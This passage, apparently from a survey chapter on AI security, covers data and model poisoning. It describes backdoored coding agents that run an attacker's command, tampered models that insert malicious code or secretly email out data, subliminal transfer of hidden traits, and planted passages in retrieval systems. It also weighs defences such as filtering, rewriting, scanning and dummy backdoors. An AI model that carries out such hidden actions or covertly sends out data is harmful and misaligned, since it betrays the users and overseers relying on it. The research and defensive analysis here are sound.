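A poisoned coding agent can do harm before anyone reads its output, whereas a false statement about a vaccine does harm only when somebody believes it and acts on it. A coding agent is a language model connected to software that carries out what the model writes. The user describes a task, the model writes a command, and the computer runs it, often with the user's access to files, passwords and company systems. If poisoned data has trained the model to write an attacker's command, the computer may run that too.

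The pretraining backdoors described so far mostly changed what a model wrote to a reader. Hu and colleagues asked whether poisoning only the pretraining data could make an agent take a harmful action, even after the clean training that turns a language model into an agent. Their planted command would let the attacker run code on the user's machine and later replace that code without altering the model again.

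### Three stages of clean training

The attacker in this experiment is fairly weak. They can only add documents to the pretraining data, up to 0.1% of the total. They don't know the model's design, the rest of the data or how requests to the finished agent will be formatted. They also have no access to post-training, for which developers usually collect their own data privately.

Hu and colleagues trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text. The models used Qwen3, an open model design from the Chinese company Alibaba, and had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Each then went through three stages of post-training on clean data.

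The first stage was supervised fine-tuning, with five passes over about 144,000 examples. Nearly half were command-line tasks with suitable answers, and the rest were general questions and safe replies to sensitive requests. This stage also taught the model the format of a conversation between a user and an agent.

The second was direct preference optimisation, a way of learning from human preferences without a separate reward model. It used 9,369 pairs of answers, each with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$ to the same prompt $x$. If $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to an answer, and $\pi_0$ the probability that it gave before this stage began, the loss for one pair is

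$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant, here 0.2. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. All the pairs in this experiment concerned safety in conversation.

In the third stage, reinforcement learning, the model practised on 200 command-line tasks whose results software could check. It made 16 attempts at a task, and each attempt $i$ received a reward $r_i$. The training algorithm compared that reward with the average for the other 15:

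$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{15}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j .$$

It then made attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely.

The backdoor was mostly invisible after pretraining and appeared after the first of these stages. Hu and colleagues explain that a freshly pretrained model hasn't learned the conversation format, so it rarely responds to a request with any command. Once fine-tuning has taught it to do so, the association it learned in pretraining can affect which command it writes. In the one exception, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with the more effective trigger wrote the planted command on 85% of test prompts straight after pretraining. The other two models with the same size and trigger did so on about 4% or less.

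The later training stages hardly changed the attack's success rate. For the 4-billion-parameter models, it averaged 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. The formulas suggest why. Preference training acts directly only on the answers in its pairs, and none of these concerned the planted behaviour. Reinforcement learning can discourage a command only if the model writes it during this training, and the model almost never does so without the trigger.

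This seems to conflict with the experiment in which Souly and colleagues nearly erased a fine-tuned backdoor by training on 100,000 clean examples. The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but the pretraining data for Hu and colleagues' models included roughly half a million poisoned documents, far more than any of the fine-tuning tests used.

### How often the agents wrote the command

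The team tested two kinds of trigger. One was ordinary text that might appear in a user's own request, so the attacker would not need to do anything after training. The other was a rare string that the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. Poisoned text that stated a rule worked better than text that gave examples of the behaviour. The figures below are for the text that stated a rule, averaged over three training runs at a poisoning rate of 0.1% and measured after all three stages.

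| Parameters | Ordinary text, at least once in 32 tries | Ordinary text, single try | Rare string, at least once in 32 tries | Rare string, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues prefer the 32-try figures because a deployed agent would encounter the trigger many times, across many users. But the single-try figure for the largest model, 51%, is already serious.

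The backdoor in the 1.7-billion-parameter models was also uneven, producing the command often on some prompts, or in some training runs, and seldom on others. If these models had the same 10.9% chance of writing the command on every try, they would do so at least once in 32 tries on $1 - 0.891^{32} \approx 97.5\%$ of prompts. The actual figure was 51.9%. The three training runs at this size had 32-try rates from 24% to 84%.

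As 凤凰网 pointed out, the 92.7% does not measure how often malicious code ran. A second language model examined samples of the outputs that contained the command and judged that 98.5% of those produced by the ordinary-text trigger would have worked as written. An agent that ran its output unchecked would therefore have executed nearly all of these commands.

The ordinary-text trigger was far more effective than the rare string, but part of the difference may come from testing them on different tasks. The researchers tested the ordinary-text trigger on requests to set up software or machines, where a command like the attacker's might not look out of place. They tested the rare string on unrelated tasks, after deliberately removing requests to download or install anything.

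After post-training, the poisoned models never wrote the planted command on a standard test of 300 command-line requests, which did not contain the trigger. When the trigger was removed from the rare-string prompts, at most 0.06% of outputs contained the command. Models pretrained without poison never wrote it, with or without a trigger. The team did not test the setup requests without the ordinary-text trigger, so it is less clear how selective that backdoor was. That backdoor responded just as often to examples of the trigger that were absent from the poisoned documents as to those that were present, which means the models had learned a general pattern.

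Ordinary capability tests did not reveal the poisoning either. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model. After post-training, they got the first word of a command right 67.2% of the time and matched the reference command exactly 11.5% of the time. The unpoisoned model's rates were 64.6% and 11.9%.

### Larger models and smaller doses

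Hu and colleagues conclude that attacks succeed more often as models grow, and they expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. The trend is strong for the ordinary-text trigger, where the lowest success rate among the three 4-billion-parameter runs, 88%, was higher than the highest among the 1.7-billion-parameter runs. For the rare string, the results at different sizes overlap, and in the single runs with a smaller dose, described earlier, the middle-sized model was by far the most vulnerable. The trend also covers only three sizes, all tiny by commercial standards, so it is a good reason to test larger models but weak evidence for predicting how vulnerable they are.

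The dose was also large, at 0.1% of 100 billion tokens. That is 100 million tokens, nearly 240 times the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The lowest poisoning rate that had any effect was 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to the size of those 250 documents. At that rate, the 4-billion-parameter model wrote the command at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of prompts. In a single try, it did so 0.07% of the time, or about once in 1,400 outputs.

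This result comes from one training run, and a run with 20 times as much poison scored slightly lower, at 0.8%. Both runs scored zero on the same tasks without the trigger, so the effect was probably real, but it was close to the limit of what the test could detect. Both also used the weaker trigger. Nobody has tried the ordinary-text trigger in the 4-billion-parameter model at this dose. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, with the same number of documents, that trigger barely worked after fine-tuning and had stopped working by the end of post-training.

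The near-failure at this dose is unsurprising because the model has to reproduce an exact command and keep the association through three further stages of training. An attacker would need to get about half a million documents into a collection of this size to achieve the 92.7% result. Hu and colleagues placed theirs directly in a dataset that had already been filtered, so they didn't test how many would have survived the filters. They also note that many developers now give extra weight to high-quality text towards the end of pretraining, with unknown effects on a backdoor.

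The study also tested only a fixed command. A backdoored agent that added a subtle flaw to each program, adapted to the surrounding code, would be harder to notice. Hu and colleagues leave open whether poisoning the pretraining data could make that behaviour last. Attackers with access to a later stage may find it easier. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes earlier work in which poisoned code repositories led a coding model to suggest vulnerable code for particular tasks. None of this is evidence that existing commercial agents contain such a backdoor, as 凤凰网 also cautioned.

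### Poisoned fine-tuning sets

Most companies adapt a finished model instead of pretraining their own. An attacker can therefore skip the pretraining data and supply either the data for the adaptation or the model itself. Minnich and colleagues, from Microsoft's security research group and its AI Red Team (which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses), treat both as supply-chain attacks. In conventional software, such an attack can compromise a company through a component it downloaded in good faith.

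Poisoning fine-tuning takes far less data than poisoning pretraining. The survey of agent security cites a study in which 100 poisoned examples of instructions and answers were enough to manipulate a model's predictions on a wide range of tasks. Pallakonda and colleagues needed between 750 and 1,000 to make an agent take a hidden extra action. An attacker who publishes a whole dataset for others to use could easily include that many.

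Agents are also open to a kind of poisoning that ordinary chatbots are not. To avoid paying people for demonstrations, some developers have a strong model carry out tasks on real websites and train a cheaper model on the record of what it did. Anyone who runs one of those websites can influence this training data without publishing a dataset or knowing that anyone is collecting one.

### Shared checkpoints

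An attacker who supplies the model can train it themselves, so this is strictly model poisoning rather than data poisoning. The attacker doesn't have to worry about poisoned data being diluted or filtered out, or about further training before release, but does face the difficulty of persuading someone to download the model.

In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the code-security company Semgrep, tested how much money and time it would take to make such a model. *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026) puts the figures at under $100 and about an hour. (An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download.) According to a Russian-language report, *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта* (Antipov, 2026), Paxton-Fear first trained a model to write code in a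 different style, and it kept to that style even when told directly to go back. She then used ten training examples to make it write code with a security hole that let an attacker run commands. The model kept doing this on new requests and on subjects the examples didn't cover. She also found larger models easier to alter than small ones.

Antipov used far fewer examples than Pallakonda and colleagues, 10 against 750, but the two tasks differ. Antipov calls the result a backdoor but mentions no trigger. A model that always writes insecure code has less to learn than one that must misbehave on cue and act normally otherwise, and a careful user would be more likely to catch it. Antipov also gives no success rate or number of test prompts. The test is good evidence that tampering can take very few examples, but it is little evidence of how reliable or well hidden the result would be.

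*The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes a test by the security company AISLE that covers part of that gap. A researcher working alone altered several open-weight models, each on a single graphics processor in 14 minutes to a few hours. When asked to change files in the one software project the researcher had targeted, the altered models put malicious code into every output. They behaved normally on every other task the researcher tried. As with Hu and colleagues' ordinary-text trigger, the victim sets off the backdoor by doing their job.

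The harm need not involve code. Antipov also describes a model made by David Kaplan, who leads AI security research at the company Origin. When the model worked on drug-development tasks, it used its email tool to send data out without telling the user. Prompt injection can produce the same result, but it relies on a malicious web page or message that a defender could find. In Kaplan's model, the instruction was in the parameters from the start.

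A company that downloads a tampered model often fine-tunes it again on its own clean data. Gu and colleagues found in 2017 that a road-sign backdoor partly survived such retraining, and Hu and colleagues' results with agents suggest that language models can behave similarly. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) studies this persistence in agents, to help developers judge how far they can rely on harmless later training to remove a backdoor. Its researchers say they will not release the backdoored models.

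### What a buyer can check

Semgrep, Paxton-Fear's employer, argues in *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) that even open-weight models are much harder to inspect than conventional software and that no current tool reliably detects tampering. It calls for independent auditors and for provenance standards (agreed ways to record where a model came from and what went into it).

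*Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, a reply on the security blog flyingpenguin, accepts the need for provenance but disputes the pessimism about open models. Tampering with a published model changes its cryptographic hash, so a customer who accepts only the original developer's signed release, and checks its hash, will never run the altered copy. Existing methods for finding backdoors also need access to a model's internals, which only open weights give to outsiders. The provider of a closed service can replace the model at any time, and customers may not know.

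The blog is right about tampered copies. A hash check would have stopped all three demonstrations above if the attacker had tried to pass the model off as somebody else's release. It wouldn't help a customer who knowingly downloads a stranger's specialised version, which is a common reason to visit a model-sharing site. It also wouldn't help if the developer unknowingly trained on poisoned web text, as in Hu and colleagues' experiment, because the official release would contain the backdoor and its hash would be correct.

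For that case, flyingpenguin suggests having an independent party retrain the model from documented data and check whether the result matches. This requires the developer to publish the training data as well as the weights. It is also expensive, since pretraining the 4-billion-parameter model took 16 high-end processors four and a half days, and commercial models need far more.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), published nine months before the study by Minnich and colleagues, calls for integrity protections at every step from development to deployment. The argument for covering deployment as well is that a buyer can never be sure about the earlier steps. Hu and colleagues consider this the more practical place to defend an agent, because whatever the trigger was, the agent must eventually try to carry out a particular action. They list several measures:

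- running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which it cannot reach the rest of the machine
- giving it only the permissions that its task requires
- allowing only approved commands, or asking a person to confirm risky ones
- having a separate classifier examine each action before it runs

These measures suit the fixed command in their experiment, which a filter could recognise or a sandbox could contain. They would also have a fair chance of stopping Kaplan's model if sending an email required the user's approval. They are less useful against the models that Paxton-Fear and AISLE made, because a coding agent has permission to write code. The flawed program leaves the sandbox when the user accepts it, and it may run for years on machines the agent never had access to.

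## Defending language models against poisoned training data

Restricting what a trained agent may do can't prevent every kind of harm, so developers also need to keep poisoned examples out of the training data or remove their effects afterwards.

### Provenance and filtering

Hu and colleagues recommend favouring trusted sources, giving less weight to anonymous web text and screening the rest. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published joint guidance, *AI Data Security*, with agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. They also advise organisations to get data from reliable sources, and to keep records of where it came from, use cryptographic hashes to check that nobody has altered it, and digitally sign approved changes.

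These measures would stop split-view poisoning, but not poison that was already on a page when a crawler first collected it. With good records, a developer who later discovers a poisoned source can still find out which models trained on it.

Screening is hard because a small number of poisoned documents may be enough for an attack to work. If 5,000 enter a crawl and a filter catches 95% of them, 250 remain, which is the number the gibberish backdoor needed. Hu and colleagues therefore say that filters need near-perfect recall.

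The filters that developers already use weren't built to catch poison. Graf and colleagues tested them in a simulation of comments planted on web pages. Of the pages with planted comments, 28.8% passed simple rules about things like length and repetition. Of those, 40.4% passed the language checks, and 47.1% of the pages still left passed a quality classifier, so 5.5% of the original pages passed every filter. But only 7.2% of pages with ordinary comments passed the same filters. The filters removed most of the poison mainly because they remove most pages of this kind, and they barely distinguished planted comments from real ones.

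Removing duplicate documents made no difference, since the same comment on two different pages still leaves two different documents. Text extraction did keep all planted advertisements out of the training text, because their content doesn't appear in a page's plain text.

Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker would have to try commenting on between 100,000 and 1 million pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the final data, which they consider feasible with automation. The estimate probably understates how hard the attack is, because their comments averaged 37.5 words, much shorter than the documents in the gibberish experiment.

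### Rewriting the training examples

Instead of deciding which examples to reject, a developer can have a language model reword all of them. Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, tested this on fine-tuning data. Their method first searches a trusted collection for harmless examples that resemble the suspect one. A separate model turns each text $x$ into a list of numbers $\phi(x)$, and the search ranks every trusted example $b$ by

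$$\frac{\phi(x)\cdot\phi(b)}{\|\phi(x)\|\,\|\phi(b)\|},$$

which is highest when the two lists point in the same direction. The rewriting model then receives the closest matches, an instruction to make the text safe, and the suspect example. The developer trains only on the rewritten versions. Rewording can break up a trigger or remove the harmful content paired with it, and the matches give the rewriter a model of what acceptable text looks like.

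Halloran and Bhatt prove that supplying harmless examples makes a harmless rewrite more likely than the instruction alone does. They don't prove how much more likely, so the case for the method depends on their experiments. These covered five known backdoors, all meant to make a model comply with harmful requests, and four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Defence | When it acts | Average attack success rate |
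|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74.6% |
| Rewriting with harmless examples | Before training | 30.7% |
| Rewriting with a safety instruction only | Before training | 40.2% |
| Plain paraphrasing | Before training | 41.0% |
| CROW, which keeps the model's layers consistent with one another | During training | 68.6% |
| CleanGen, which replaces suspicious tokens | As the model answers | 49.0% |
| Storing the parameters less precisely | After training | 71.5% |

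Rewriting was clearly the best of these on average, but the backdoors still worked on about three in ten prompts. The rate ranged from 16.5% for Qwen2.5-7B to 44.6% for Llama-3.1-8B.

Halloran and Bhatt also tried poison without a trigger, by mixing 2% harmful examples into a fine-tuning set of 5,000. This raised the share of harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B complied with from 2.1% to 72.0%. Rewriting with harmless examples brought it down to 33.4%, while plain paraphrasing didn't help (73.3%). The defence prevented more than half of the increase, but the model still complied with far more harmful requests than before fine-tuning.

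In one test, rewriting increased the total time for preparing the data, training and answering from 4.7 to 6.5 minutes. CleanGen took 33.7 minutes, nearly all of it spent answering, so the delay would recur whenever the model was used. To check whether rewriting harmed ordinary performance, Halloran and Bhatt trained four models on a rewritten clean dataset. None had a lower average score across seven benchmarks than when trained on the original text.

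These tests used only attacks from earlier work, so they don't show how well rewriting would work against an attacker who expected it. Koh and colleagues' experience with data filters is a reason for caution.

### Subliminal learning

Filtering by content can miss poison that isn't visible in the content, as Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything besides numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often says "cat". Clarke and colleagues' number lists, which made a model answer in German, were the same kind of data.

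The original explanation depends on the two models having the same starting parameters, as Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, point out. A simplified version of the argument goes like this. Suppose both models start from parameters $\theta_0$, and a little training moves the teacher to $\theta_0 + \Delta$, which gives it the trait. Let $J(x)$ describe how the outputs for input $x$ respond to small parameter changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J(x)\Delta$. If the student learns to reduce the squared difference, its first training step is approximately

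$$u = \eta \sum_x J(x)^{\top} J(x)\,\Delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad u\cdot\Delta = \eta \sum_x \|J(x)\Delta\|^2 \ge 0,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the inputs are about, so training on numbers can also shift a preference for animals. If the student starts from different parameters, it has a different $J$, and the guarantee disappears.

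In most later experiments, a shared starting model matters a great deal, but the results differ on whether it is essential. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between the OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found a little transfer between different models, using a million number lists from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. A Llama student trained on these lists named cats in a few percent of its answers, compared with none of 1,000 before training. A Qwen student named cats in 57–80% of its answers.

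Tang and colleagues ran the most systematic test, using small models. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any control, and their median gain was 35 percentage points. When the two differed in both starting parameters and the order of their pretraining data, only 19% of students exceeded every control, and the median gain was 0.8 points. There was also a weak effect between models of different designs.

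The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found it only with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a lightweight form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small correction to them. It disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. In one experiment, a Qwen model answered "wolf" 50.4% of the time under the system prompt used in training, but only 12.9% without a system prompt. The rate before training was 8.9%. However, Tang and colleagues did get transfer while training all the parameters of a 160-million-parameter model, so "artifact" in the title of Nief and colleagues' paper is too strong.

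*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that a backdoor can pass between models in this way. The teacher model answered in French if the prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on the teacher's number lists, which contained neither names nor French, answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with women's names and none with men's names. But this student learned from the teacher's probabilities for many possible next tokens, and a published dataset normally contains only the text. In another of the paper's experiments, a student learned part of a numerical task from the probabilities but none of it from the text alone.

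A data poisoner can often meet the need for a shared starting model, because many developers fine-tune the same few open-weight models. *Phantom Transfer*, which adapts subliminal learning to ordinary written answers, shows that hidden preferences can also pass between model families. The paper tested 11 defences that work on the data, including one that paraphrased every example and one that used exact knowledge of how the attack worked. None reliably removed the effect. However, most of the datasets contained only poisoned examples, and the effect weakened as the poisoned share fell, so a developer who mixes data from many sources would be safer.

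Filtering is still useful despite these results, because most known poison contains something suspicious. But reading the text may not be enough, so a developer who trains on text written by AI should also record which model wrote it and who controlled that model. *Phantom Transfer* also recommends auditing the finished model, which sometimes revealed the attack when checks on the data had not.

### Scanning a finished code model

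CodeScan, a scanner for models that complete program code, is the best counterexample so far to Semgrep's argument that no current tool reliably detects tampering. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes the scanner, which is designed for a defender who can only send the model prompts and read the answers.

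CodeScan relies on a side effect of poisoning. Once a poisoned model has written the first token of the planted code, it tends to write the rest, even without the trigger. The scanner can therefore search for the planted code and ignore the trigger:

1. The defender chooses a type of security flaw and 20 harmless pieces of unfinished code in which it could occur.
2. The scanner adds the same token to the end of all 20 and collects the model's completions.
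3. It reduces each completion to its grammatical structure, ignoring names and values, and groups the ones that match.
4. If one or two structures stand out, a second language model checks them for the flaw. Otherwise the scanner tries the next token.

To judge whether any structure stands out, CodeScan compares the sizes of the largest groups and also calculates the entropy of the grouping. If the completions fall into $K$ groups with shares $p_1,\dots,p_K$, the entropy is

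$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log_2 p_i .$$

It reaches its maximum, $\log_2 K$, when all the groups are the same size. A value near the maximum means the completions have little in common, so the scanner can skip the slower check by the second model.

Yan and colleagues fine-tuned 117 models, with four kinds of attack and three types of flaw. CodeScan flagged all 84 of the attacked models with 7 billion parameters, and its precision figures imply that it recovered the correct flaw in 81 of them. It also wrongly flagged two of the 27 clean models (7.4%). An earlier scanner, BAIT, wrongly flagged about 70% of the clean models because it looks for repeated wording instead of repeated structure, and ordinary code is repetitive. A CodeScan scan took about an hour on average and doesn't affect the model's performance, because it doesn't change the model.

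The team also tested CodeScan against attackers who knew about it. One varied the amount of poisoned data, looking for a level high enough for the attack to work but too low for CodeScan to detect. The team found no such level, and CodeScan could recover the planted code even when the attack was still unreliable. Another attacker planted three differently built versions of the same flaw in one model. CodeScan missed one of them, but finding either of the others was enough to flag the model.

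This is strong evidence for the flaws that the team tested. The main weakness is that the defender has to name the type of flaw in advance, so a clean result is no evidence that other types are absent. The 20 prompts also have to resemble the situation the attacker had in mind. AISLE's altered models misbehaved only when working on one particular software project, so a scan with prompts from other projects might well miss the flaw.

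### Removing a backdoor by planting another

A scan can give a developer a reason to reject a model but doesn't repair it. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, propose a way to repair a model without finding the backdoor's trigger. The defender plants a second backdoor that has the same purpose as the suspected one but a known trigger, then trains the model to respond properly to that trigger. If both backdoors use the same internal mechanism, this training should disable both.

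To test whether they do, the researchers measured what a trigger changes inside a model. Write $h_\ell(x)$ for the model's internal activity at layer $\ell$ on input $x$, and $g(x,t)$ for the same input with trigger $t$ added. The average change over a set of inputs $D$ is

$$\text{TAC}_\ell(t) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big[h_\ell(g(x,t)) - h_\ell(x)\big].$$

They compared these changes for pairs of triggers that both made a model comply with harmful requests. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, pairs of the same type scored 0.8–1.0 in the middle and later layers. Pairs as different as an odd word and a writing style still scored 0.6–0.8.

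In the main experiment, the defender receives a finished model with a backdoor. The researchers used 200 examples to plant the dummy backdoor and 200 to remove it. To keep the model safe during the process, they also included examples of refusals. They tested three types of unknown trigger on each of three models. The table gives the range across the triggers. GPT-4o scored helpfulness out of 10.

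| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Helpfulness before | Helpfulness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78–93% | 1–7% | 5.04–5.30 | 5.19–5.44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75–88% | 1–3% | 5.05–5.22 | 5.09–5.34 |
| Mistral-7B | 55–87% | 0–1% | 4.58–4.63 | 4.04–4.16 |

The dummy backdoor seems to be essential. Without it, training the Llama model to refuse harmful requests left the unknown backdoors working 24–88% of the time. CROW did little here, as in Halloran and Bhatt's tests. Llama and Qwen had no substantial loss of usefulness, but Mistral lost about a tenth of its score, although Iwahana and colleagues report no substantial loss overall. The method also worked on Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Each result comes from a single run.

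The defender has to know what the attacker wanted. When the dummy backdoor made the model insult the user and the unknown one made it comply with harmful requests, removing the first barely affected the second. Souly and colleagues' targeted retraining had the same limitation. A developer could plant several dummy backdoors for different purposes, but this would cost more, might harm the model, and would still miss any purpose nobody had thought of.

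An attacker who knew about the defence would be at some disadvantage, because the defender adds the dummy backdoor only after receiving the model, but the researchers did not test the defence against such an attacker.

### Defences at pretraining scale

The tests of rewriting, CodeScan and the dummy backdoor all used poison added during fine-tuning. The poison was also fairly concentrated, at 1–5% of the data in most of CodeScan's tests and about 1% in Iwahana and colleagues' main experiment, compared with 0.00016% for the largest model in the gibberish experiment. A scanner or a repair might work just as well on a backdoor from pretraining, but none of these tests covered that case.

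Graf and colleagues tested real pretraining filters on a sample of about 180,000 pages from Common Crawl, and found that rewriting web text removes gibberish more reliably than false claims. Further training on clean data has given mixed results. Souly and colleagues, who leave filtering and detection to future work, think further training may eventually remove some backdoors, but the backdoors in Hu and colleagues' agents survived it. Certified voting works for small image classifiers, but it splits the training data among models, so each language model would learn from only a fraction of the text.

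Researchers can now test a defence against poisoned pretraining data without the expense of pretraining a model themselves. *Gaperon* (2025) released a family of English-French language models for this purpose, with two harmless backdoors deliberately put into the pretraining data. One trigger switches the model's output from English to French and the other from English to German. Tests on these models could show whether a defence copes with poison from pretraining, although a switch of language is much easier to notice than a subtle flaw in generated code.

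## Planted passages in retrieval systems

The defences in the previous section apply to what a model learns in training, so they do not protect a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system from false documents it finds when answering a question.

### How the search works

A RAG system cuts its documents into passages, often of about 100 words. An encoder, usually a small neural network, then turns each passage into a vector, which is a list of several hundred numbers. The encoder is trained to give similar vectors to texts about the same thing. The system stores these vectors in advance.

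When somebody asks a question $Q$, an encoder turns that into a vector too, and the system compares it with the vector of every passage $T_i$. One common score is the dot product,

$$s(Q, T_i) = f_Q(Q)\cdot f_T(T_i),$$

where $f_Q$ and $f_T$ are the encoders for questions and passages. The dot product multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. If vectors had only two numbers and the question's were (2, 1), a passage at (3, 1) would score 7 and a passage at (1, 2) would score 4. The system takes the $k$ passages with the highest scores, often five or ten, and puts them into the language model's input along with the question.

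The score measures relevance, not truth. For a question about a mountain's height, a passage that gives the wrong height scores about as well as one that gives the right height. The language model can check a passage only against what it learned in training and the other passages it receives.

### PoisonedRAG

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) studied an attacker who picks a question and a false answer, then adds a few passages to the collection. The attacker cannot read the rest of the collection or send queries to the language model. A planted passage succeeds only if the search ranks it among the top $k$ for the question and the language model gives the attacker's answer after reading it.

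Comparisons with simpler attacks show that both conditions matter. Passages that the search nearly always found, but that made no false claim, produced the attacker's answer at most 6% of the time. False claims not adapted to the search succeeded for 69% of questions in one collection and 57% in another, where the search found fewer than half of them. In a third collection, the search found nearly all of them and they succeeded for 100% of questions, so plain false text can sometimes be enough without any technical skill.

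The main experiments used 100 questions from each of three standard collections, with five planted passages per question. The figures below are for Google's PaLM 2 and an attacker who knows nothing about the encoder.

| Collection | Source | Clean passages | Correct answers without an attack | Attacker's answer after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 2,681,468 | 70% | 97% |
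| HotpotQA | Wikipedia | 5,233,329 | 80% | 99% |
| MS MARCO | Web pages | 8,841,823 | 83% | 91% |

Across eight language models, the success rate ranged from 88% to 99%. Giving the attacker full knowledge of the encoder made little difference. The attack worked equally well on a copy of Wikipedia split into 21 million passages. The system retrieved a planted passage for only 0.3% of 1,000 unrelated questions, and none of its answers to them changed, so an ordinary quality test would probably miss the attack.

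The size of the collection matters so little because a planted passage only has to rank among the top few results. Five passages are about 0.0002% of the Natural Questions collection, but they made up 96% of what the language model read for the targeted questions. Retrieving more passages dilutes the planted ones. When the system retrieved 50, so that at most a tenth were planted, the attack's success rate on HotpotQA fell to 41%, which is still high. Reading 50 passages for every question also takes a lot of computation.

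Two more elaborate RAG designs, which check whether the retrieved passages are relevant or useful, still gave the attacker's answer to 73–87% of questions. This is unsurprising, since the planted passages are relevant. An agent that could search several times before answering gave the attacker's answer to 52–72% of questions.

These experiments assume that the attacker can add passages to the collection and knows the question more or less word for word. The first assumption is reasonable for a collection built from public web pages, but adding passages to a company's internal files requires an insider or an intruder. All the questions had short factual answers, and the models are now several years old.

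PoisonedRAG needs five planted passages per question, but the attack that Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* needs only one. They report that it succeeded more often than earlier attacks on three datasets and got past four defences. They also argue that PoisonedRAG works only when planted passages outnumber those that support the correct answer. They checked 50 questions from the Natural Questions dataset and found that most had fewer than three passages supporting the correct answer among the top five.

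### Filtering and clustering

The simplest defence is to examine each retrieved passage and discard any that look suspicious. Perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is to predict, can expose garbled text, but a language model wrote PoisonedRAG's false claims, so they read smoothly. Zou and colleagues found that a perplexity threshold strict enough to catch most planted passages also rejected a large share of clean ones. Deleting exact duplicates did not help, because the planted passages all differed. Rewording the question before the search reduced the attack's success rate only from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions.

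Passages planted for the same question do tend to resemble one another, since they all support the same false answer. Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TrustRAG*, use this in a defence with two stages. The first stage splits the retrieved passages into two clusters, $C_1$ and $C_2$, by a standard method called k-means. It looks for the split that minimises

$$\sum_{j=1}^{2}\;\sum_{i \in C_j} \| v_i - \mu_j \|^2,$$

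where $v_i$ is the vector of passage $i$ and $\mu_j$ is the average vector of cluster $j$. If one cluster is unusually tight, the system removes it. A check on shared wording is meant to stop it from throwing out a cluster that mixes one planted passage with clean ones.

In the second stage, the language model first writes what it can about the question from its training, without the passages. It then compares this text with the remaining passages, discards those that conflict or are irrelevant, and answers from whichever source seems more reliable. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B gave the attacker's answer on Natural Questions.

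| Share of passages planted | No defence | Clustering only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 73% | 50% | 9% |
| 40% | 93% | 2% | 1% |
| 60% | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| 80% | 98% | 19% | 1% |
| 100% | 98% | 6% | 2% |

The first row covers a single planted passage. Clustering helps little in this case because the passage has no others to cluster with, so the defence relies mostly on its second stage. The complete defence roughly doubled the time per question.

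These questions suited the second stage, which depends on what the model already knows, because the same model answered 70% of them correctly without any passages. But people often use RAG because the model doesn't know the answer, for example when the question concerns yesterday's news or a company's own contracts. In those cases, the model would have little to check a false passage against.

### Answering from each passage separately

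*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the model's own knowledge is no help. Its defence, RobustRAG, also works without trying to identify planted passages. The language model answers the question several times, normally seeing only one passage each time, and the system combines the answers. As in Levine and Feizi's voting defence, each bad item can corrupt only one vote.

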